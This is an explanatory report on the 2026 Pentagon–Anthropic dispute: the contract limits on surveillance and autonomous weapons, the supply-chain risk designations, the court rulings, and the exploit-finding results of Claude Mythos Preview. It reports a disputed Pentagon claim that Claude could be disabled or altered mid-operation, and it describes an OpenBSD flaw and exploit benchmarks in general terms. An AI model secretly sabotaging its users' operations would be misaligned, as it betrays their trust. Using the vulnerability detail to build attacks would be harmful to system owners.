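# The 2026 White House plan to let federal agencies use Anthropic despite its supply-chain risk designation

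## How the government came to bar Anthropic

On 28 April 2026 the news site Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let federal agencies adopt new AI models from Anthropic, including its most powerful, Mythos Preview, despite the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify it. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier could endanger government systems, and it allows the government to exclude that supplier from certain contracts. The Pentagon had issued its finding against Anthropic eight weeks earlier, after a dispute over a contract term.

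### Claude in government before the dispute

Anthropic is an American company that develops AI systems, publishes research on their effects and campaigns for AI safety. Co-founder Dario Amodei runs the company. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned to produce language from enormous amounts of text. Claude can also carry out tasks for a user when it has access to other software. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated its annual revenue at $14 billion based on its sales at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

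Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's government work. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but presented this history as undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, models Anthropic built for national security customers and delivered through partner companies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often than the ordinary product when given classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in languages and dialects important to national security work. Only people who work in classified settings can use them.

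The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude also received the highest federal cloud security approvals for unclassified work.

In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build working prototypes, including models adapted to the Pentagon's data. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranged for all three branches of government to have Claude for up to a year at $1 per agency. The deal covered Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, the second of which can handle sensitive but unclassified work (GSA, 2025).

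Claude reached classified military networks largely through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces, and for some time it had no competitor there. In late February 2026 it was still the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). One defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

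### The clause and the two limits

Customers who use Claude agree to a usage policy that lists what they may not do with it. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always contained two limits, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which means using Claude to run weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. These limits were only promises in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

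In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the supplier cannot prohibit any use that the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not give up the two limits. From 4 December Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording.

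Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to all AI contracts. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, does not mention Anthropic. It is a plan for an "AI-first" military, and most of it concerns speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what their makers intend. He also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that instruction, Anthropic's existing terms could not stay in place without an exception.

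The dispute had by then begun to become public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm lines against the abuse of AI by democracies, and gave an interview on the subject to the *New York Times* on 12 February. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an unnamed senior administration official as saying that "everything's on the table", including an end to the relationship. The official's reason was that it was often unclear what the two limits covered, and the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

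American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The same official said an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael later repeated a version of the accusation in a court declaration, without naming the executive, and it remains in dispute. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

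### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth and Amodei met on Tuesday 24 February. Hegseth brought his deputy, two undersecretaries, his chief spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and the government has not contested her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none had ever raised such concerns, and that none would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say that Claude was insecure. He said that if Anthropic had not accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

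As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president compel private companies to accept and prioritise particular contracts when national defence requires it. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the supply of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that this time the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. That would have been a much more hostile use of the law than usual. A defence consultant suggested Anthropic could argue in court that the act can speed up production of goods a company already sells commercially, whereas the Pentagon wanted custom-built software. No court had to rule on that argument, and by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

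The Pentagon was already preparing to carry out the other threat before the deadline. By Wednesday, officials there had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to document how much they relied on Claude, according to an Axios report cited in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*.

On Thursday 26 February both sides stated their positions publicly. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, posted first. He wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted only to use the model for all lawful purposes, which he called a "simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from endangering military operations and troops. He added that no company would "dictate the terms" on which the military makes operational decisions. On this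 view, Anthropic's two limits were objectionable even if the Pentagon never meant to cross them, because they gave a private firm a say in decisions that belong to the military.

Amodei (2026) responded for Anthropic later that day in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. A promise to stay within the law therefore did not reassure him. He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons mainly on the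 grounds that current AI systems are not reliable enough to run them, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the systems' reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei also argued that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Hegseth had presented them as alternatives. Amodei said neither threat changed the company's position: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help with the transition if it did.

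Michael responded on X that Amodei had "a God-complex" and wanted to control the military personally, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, complained that the Pentagon was handling the matter unprofessionally by discussing it in public. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" by reports that defence officials were trying to bully a leading American company.

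### The posts of 27 February and the notices of 4 March

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". This post is the Presidential Directive. Trump accused a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and of putting American lives at risk. Agencies that already used Anthropic's products, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

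A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in a post on X (the "Hegseth Directive") to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Hegseth called the decision final and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

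Anthropic said the same day that it would fight any designation in court. In a statement quoted in the law firm Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), the company said the measure was "historically reserved for US adversaries" and would set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. The Pentagon, meanwhile, reached a deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury announced its cut-off on Monday 2 March.

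The formal paperwork came after the announcements. Michael approved a four-page memorandum on the risk on 2 March. Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March under two laws: 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which concerns the Pentagon's sensitive national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice under both laws on 4 March, but not yet the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Section 4713 determination itself arrived only on 19 March, ten days after the company had sued.

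The contract talks were still going on. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had received the designation and wrote that the company saw "no choice but to challenge it in court".

### What a designation is normally for

The Pentagon can drop an unwanted supplier through ordinary means, such as ending a contract or declining to sign the next one. Supply-chain risk laws instead deal with the danger that someone hostile will tamper with a product on its way into a government system, for instance by hiding a function in a component that later goes into a weapon.

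Congress passed what became Section 3252 after lawmakers worried in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system to spy on it or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute does not give contractors facing exclusion the usual hearing rights. Lin thought this was probably because most such adversaries are foreigners with no constitutional right to a hearing.

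The 2018 act has a similar background. Quartz (2026) described both laws as tools for protecting federal systems from foreign adversaries, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) compared Anthropic's case to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. No American company had received the label before, but that does not settle whether one could. In an April order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, three appeals judges called the meaning of a supply-chain risk under Section 4713 a "novel and difficult" question and found almost no precedent on it.

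Michael set out the Pentagon's argument for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a memorandum of 2 March. He argued that Anthropic itself might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He did not allege that a foreign power had compromised Claude. He wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become a security threat in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operational decisions, went to the press while private talks continued, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Anthropic replies that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that it never sought a part in operational decisions.

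## What each part of the ban covered, and whom it bound

Hegseth made two supply-chain risk designations against Anthropic, under two different laws, and both concerned the Pentagon's own purchases. Other measures also kept Anthropic out of government: the two posts of 27 February, an order to remove its products from military systems, and action by at least 13 civilian agencies. OMB, the White House office that instructs agencies on buying and using technology, reportedly issued an instruction as well. An exception to one of these measures would not necessarily have lifted the others.

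### The two posts

The Presidential Directive had the widest reach inside government. Trump cited no law and set no end date, and wrote that the government would "not do business with them again". He allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" but did not say which other agencies that included. He could withdraw the directive at any time, without the findings or notices that the supply-chain laws require.

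The post did not address other private companies, but a ban on "all use" could easily cover Claude inside a contractor's product. The State Department understood it that way. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, staff there were told in internal messages "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

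Besides ordering the designation, the Hegseth Directive barred the military's contractors and suppliers from all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Taken literally, this would have applied to Google, which held its own Pentagon AI award. Anthropic's disclosure statement to the appeals court names Google and Amazon Web Services as the two companies that each own 10% or more of Anthropic.

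The government conceded in court that no law supported the commercial ban. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth's words could not have had their apparent effect because he lacked the power to give such an order. But Hegseth did not withdraw the order, and at a hearing in March a government lawyer declined to agree to an injunction against it, saying that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Lin noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

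Contractors therefore had reason to worry about an order with no legal basis. Several law firms suggested that clients reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the government's measures.

### The two designations

On 5 March, the day after Anthropic received notice of both designations, the Pentagon announced that Anthropic and its products were "deemed a supply chain risk, effective immediately", as Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The announcement did not distinguish between the two laws. But in September the government told an appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

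The laws define the danger in similar but not identical words:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology generally, including software and cloud services |
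| The purpose of the interference | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
| Who may use the law | The defence secretary, for the Pentagon | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |

The wording of Section 4713 favors the government. It refers to "any person", so the Pentagon does not have to show that an American company is an "adversary", and its phrase "otherwise manipulate" is looser than "otherwise subvert". Anthropic argues that the surrounding words still describe covert and hostile acts, and that a company planning sabotage would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. It also cites the examples Congress considered in 2018: Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei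 and ZTE. Judges later reached opposite results on the two designations.

The procedures differ more than the definitions. Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, the defence secretary must:

1. consult procurement or other relevant officials, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*;
2. conclude in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply-chain risk, and that nothing milder is reasonably available;
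3. notify committees of Congress, explaining the risk, which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work.

The supplier gets no chance to respond first, and the secretary may withhold the reasons. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a joint recommendation by senior officials, based on a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. The statute contained a similar requirement in the U.S. Code's 2020 text. It now requires only consultation, but the regulation has not changed. In Anthropic's case, the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for supply-chain assessments involving AI.

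Section 4713 gives the supplier more protection. The agency must ordinarily go through these steps:

1. Its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, after reviewing any available risk assessment, on the ground that a purchase carries a significant supply-chain risk.
2. The agency notifies the supplier, shares the information behind the recommendation as far as security permits, and allows 30 days for a reply.
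3. The agency head considers the reply, consults the chief information security officer, and determines in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The determination must also state its scope.
4. The agency head notifies Congress and summarises the reasons, including which milder measures the agency considered.

An emergency exception lets the agency head act first if "an urgent national security interest" requires it. The agency must then complete the missing steps as soon as practicable and change the decision if the supplier's reply warrants it. Hegseth used this exception. He asserted the urgency in one sentence of his written determination, and the notice to Anthropic did not mention it. The officials gave a fuller reason for acting in their joint recommendation, saying that Anthropic's restrictions created significant security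 risks, including the risk that the company would manipulate Claude. Anthropic replies that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for another six months, so it could have waited 30 days for an answer.

Both laws also require the government to explain why it could not do something milder. Anthropic lists milder options such as ending its contracts, negotiating its removal as a subcontractor, or limiting the designation to projects that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon said in Lin's court that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a serious point because Claude mostly reached the military through other companies, but Michael had not made it in his memorandum of 2 March.

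### How far the designations reached

Section 3252 covers systems used for intelligence work, to command military forces, as part of a weapon, or for some similar uses. The government told Lin that the designation excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from "procurements involving national security systems". Ordinary office software at the Pentagon would often fall outside that description, as would equipment a contractor acquires only incidentally. The law does not authorize excluding a company from other agencies.

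An agency head who uses Section 4713 excludes a supplier only from that agency's purchases, although the section belongs to a law designed for the whole government, which Lawfare described as covering "potentially all federal contracts". Hegseth's notice applied every exclusion that the section allows to all of Anthropic's eligible products, in all of the Pentagon's eligible purchases. In its filing of 19 March, the Pentagon described this as a ban on Anthropic supplying "the Department" and on contractors using Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature*, reported that the Pentagon also told the court the designation was limited in scope.

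A government-wide ban would have required another procedure in the same law. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, would first have had to recommend excluding Anthropic and give the company 30 days to object. Three officials could then have issued orders: the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If all three had done so, GSA would have helped remove Anthropic from the contracts that agencies share.

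None of this appears to have happened. The law firm Wiley wrote in early April, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), that the government had issued no such exclusion order. The council must keep its notices to a supplier confidential until an order follows, so outsiders might not have known about a pending recommendation, but a recommendation alone does not bind any agency. Hegseth's use of Section 4713 covered only the Pentagon and the companies working on its contracts.

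Hegseth could withdraw or narrow either designation. His Section 3252 letter gave Anthropic 30 days to contest the decision, and Section 4713 requires the agency head to review each determination every year and amend the exclusions where appropriate. OMB has no role in either procedure. A president who wanted to end the designations would ordinarily tell the defence secretary to withdraw them.

### The order to remove Anthropic within 180 days

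A supply-chain risk designation keeps a supplier out of purchases but does not by itself remove software already in use. A two-page memorandum from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered that removal. It described Anthropic's AI as "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in all Pentagon systems and networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Commanders and other senior leaders had 180 days to remove the products, and the Pentagon was also to take Anthropic off its lists of approved vendors.

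The order therefore went well beyond the national security systems that Section 3252 covers. The Pentagon hardly needed a supply-chain law to keep Anthropic's products off its own computers, since even Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose which AI it uses. But the memorandum also extended the restriction to contractors, directing officials to write it "into all current and future contracts". The Hill reported that companies had until 2 September to stop using Anthropic's products on work tied to Pentagon contracts.

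The removal order allowed exemptions from the start, but only Davies could grant them. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quoted her as limiting them to "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and to "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations".

In court documents, Lin dates Davies's order to 5 March and Anthropic's appeal brief dates it to 6 March. The later date is almost certainly right, because CBS News and Reuters, which both saw the memorandum, say it is dated 6 March. 180 days from then is 2 September. CBS News adds that senior leaders received the memorandum the following Monday, 9 March.

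Davies then issued a second version dated 2 April, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two versions and found them almost identical, except that the new one no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Also on 2 April, Lin's preliminary injunction, a court order suspending measures until the judge decides the case, took effect against the Section 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. The new wording looks like an attempt to justify removing Anthropic as a lawful change of supplier, but the Pentagon has not explained it.

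The order took months to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, and on 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense pointed out that even reporting every use could be difficult, because a company may not know which of the programs it buys rely on Claude.

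### What civilian agencies ordered

Most civilian agencies in the court record acted in the first few days, before Davies wrote anything. GSA suspended Claude on 27 February and said that it "stands with the President". The Federal Housing Finance Agency ended all use of Anthropic's products. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model and said that its use was "strictly prohibited".

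When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced his department's cut-off on Monday, he reposted Trump's order and wrote that the Treasury was acting "[a]t the direction of @POTUS". The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewalls to block Anthropic's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, paused work that relied on Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

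Trump's order covered every agency, but some responded with steps that were less clearly final. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance", while the Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable its version and asked staff to look for alternatives. Lin found that the record did not show a completed decision by either department, or by the Commerce Department, NASA or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the National Endowment for the Arts was involved.

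The agencies later argued that they were doing "internal IT housekeeping" and choosing among optional AI models. Lin did not accept this from the eight civilian agencies that had issued clear orders to stop. Still, the argument shows that each agency's leaders could restore Claude on their own systems if they were willing to disregard the president's post or if someone suspended it.

OMB's part is much harder to document. Reporting on the White House draft of late April refers to an OMB instruction against using Anthropic, which the draft might reverse, but no text of that instruction appears to be public. Wiley wrote in early April that the government had not issued "any government-wide instructions" to carry out Trump's post, and Lin's account of how agencies complied cites none from OMB. Anthropic also conceded that it had no evidence that the Executive Office of the President, which includes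 OMB, had helped carry out the ban.

OMB may have told agencies to follow the ban informally, or in a message that never entered the court record. If so, it was passing on the president's order, since neither supply-chain law lets OMB exclude a supplier. OMB or the president could have withdrawn that instruction. The March injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) also barred the agencies it covered from taking any action to further the Presidential Directive, which would include following the instruction.

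### Four users in early March

A Treasury analyst who had been using Claude to summarise financial reports, for example, could not do so after 2 March because the Treasury had carried out the Presidential Directive. The two designations played no part in this, so the analyst would still have had no access if Hegseth had cancelled both that week. Bessent could have restored access immediately if Trump had withdrawn his post.

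The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign communications and protects classified networks, is part of the Pentagon, and almost every part of the ban applied to it. The Presidential Directive covered it as a federal agency. Its intelligence systems clearly fall within Section 3252, Section 4713 covered its other technology purchases, and Davies's order covered whatever it was already running. Yet it could lawfully keep using an existing Claude system for longer than the Treasury analyst could, since both posts allowed the Pentagon six months and Davies allowed 180 days. Its immediate problem was buying anything new from Anthropic. Trump changing his mind would not have been enough to solve that, because the designations would have remained.

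The rules were most confusing for defence contractors using Claude on Pentagon work. Section 3252 clearly applied if Anthropic was a subcontractor on a national security system. But according to Wiley's account, government lawyers told Lin's court in March that the Section 3252 designation did not forbid a contractor's programmers from using an ordinary Claude subscription to write code for such a system, though the Pentagon could prohibit it by other means. The same month, the government told the appeals court that the Section 4713 designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's products at all on Pentagon contracts.

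That second statement seems to go further than the statute. Section 4713 lets an agency reject a supplier or keep it out of subcontracts, but does not mention the tools that a contractor's staff use under a general licence. In practice, the contractor would have had to follow its customer's instructions. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, advised on 10 March that the government or a lead contractor might instruct defence contractors not to use Anthropic on covered contracts. Davies's order made such instructions likely, with a deadline in September.

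The same contractor might also have used Claude for a commercial customer, such as to run an airline's help desk. Only the Hegseth Directive prohibited this. Neither designation covered such work, nor did Davies's order, and the Presidential Directive applied to agencies. The government eventually confirmed that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. In the first days of March, however, a company that depended on Pentagon contracts had only Hegseth's public order for guidance, so it was safer to stop using Claude.

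### What held back the civilian agencies

These cases suggest that the Presidential Directive, more than the designation, kept Claude out of civilian agencies. GSA, the Office of Personnel Management and the State Department all acted on 27 February, four days before Hegseth signed either designation. State and the Treasury cited the president, and none of the agency messages that Lin quotes mentions a supply-chain finding.

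The best evidence that the Section 4713 designation did not bind civilian agencies comes from GSA's response to Lin's injunction, which suspended the Presidential Directive but left the designation in force. The injunction took effect on 2 April. The next day, according to Wiley, GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its position before the government carried out the president's order. This included GSA's internal chat service and the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts through which agencies buy. GSA could not have put Anthropic back in the catalogue if the designation had bound the civilian agencies that buy from it.

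The designation did not bind civilian officials, but it could still have discouraged them from using Claude. A manager may hesitate to buy from a company that the Pentagon calls a security risk, and the injunction did not require anyone to use Claude. Companies that serve both civilian and military customers may also prefer a single AI supplier. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, but the court's account does not show how much the designation contributed to that decision and how much Trump's order did.

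By 28 April, the designation that still had legal force was a Pentagon measure. Civilian agencies covered by the injunction could already buy from Anthropic, but the National Security Agency and the defence contractors still needed a way around the designation.

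## Mythos and why agencies wanted it

On 7 April 2026, five days after Lin's injunction let civilian agencies return to Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not intend to sell to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. It could help protect government networks, but the Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic as a supplier.

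### Anthropic's own tests

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working way to misuse it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, and earlier Claude models nearly always failed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that the new model often succeeded. It said the company had not trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

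The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked Mythos Preview, more or less, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

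One of these searches found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which numbered bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported range but not the start. Anyone who could connect to the machine could therefore send a start number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around, making the number look both lower than the gap and higher than anything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

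To compare Mythos Preview with earlier models, the researchers tested them on flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The test copied only part of the browser and left out the sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. In a separate case, however, Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities together to escape a browser's sandbox.

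Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each got past level 2 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Anthropic's largest claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This was also the hardest claim to check, because developers had yet to fix more than 99% of the vulnerabilities and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. That is good evidence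 for the reports they reviewed, but the total is an extrapolation from them.

### Outside tests and later versions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

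The second was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It took 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

AISI ran this test on a network that no staff or software was actively defending, and it did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

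AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. Anthropic gave this newer version to its partners on 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI.

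The difference matters because other companies were catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, finished AISI's first simulation in three of ten attempts. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the gap between the two companies' models on AISI's separate tasks was within the margin of error. By early May, Axios was describing GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos but not the version Anthropic released, which was much better at building exploits. Across about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the released version was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

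Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's money. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily inspected data-transfer program whose developers had already checked its code with several AI tools. It also raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

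Anthropic itself soon passed its April model. These are the versions up to early October 2026:

| Version | Available | Who could use it | Results on cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Before 7 April | Anthropic and some outside testers | Finished AISI's first network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, released version | 7 April | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts; 69% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building |
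| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Existing Mythos Preview users first | 78% on ExploitBench |
| Mythos 5.1 | By October | Security professionals approved by Anthropic | Equal to or better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests |

The ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder, and the assessment of Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* described Fable 5 as having the same abilities as Mythos 5, but with safety layers that block cybersecurity tasks or pass them to weaker models. Access to Mythos 5 was to widen in coordination with the US government. Anthropic temporarily suspended both models after their launch.

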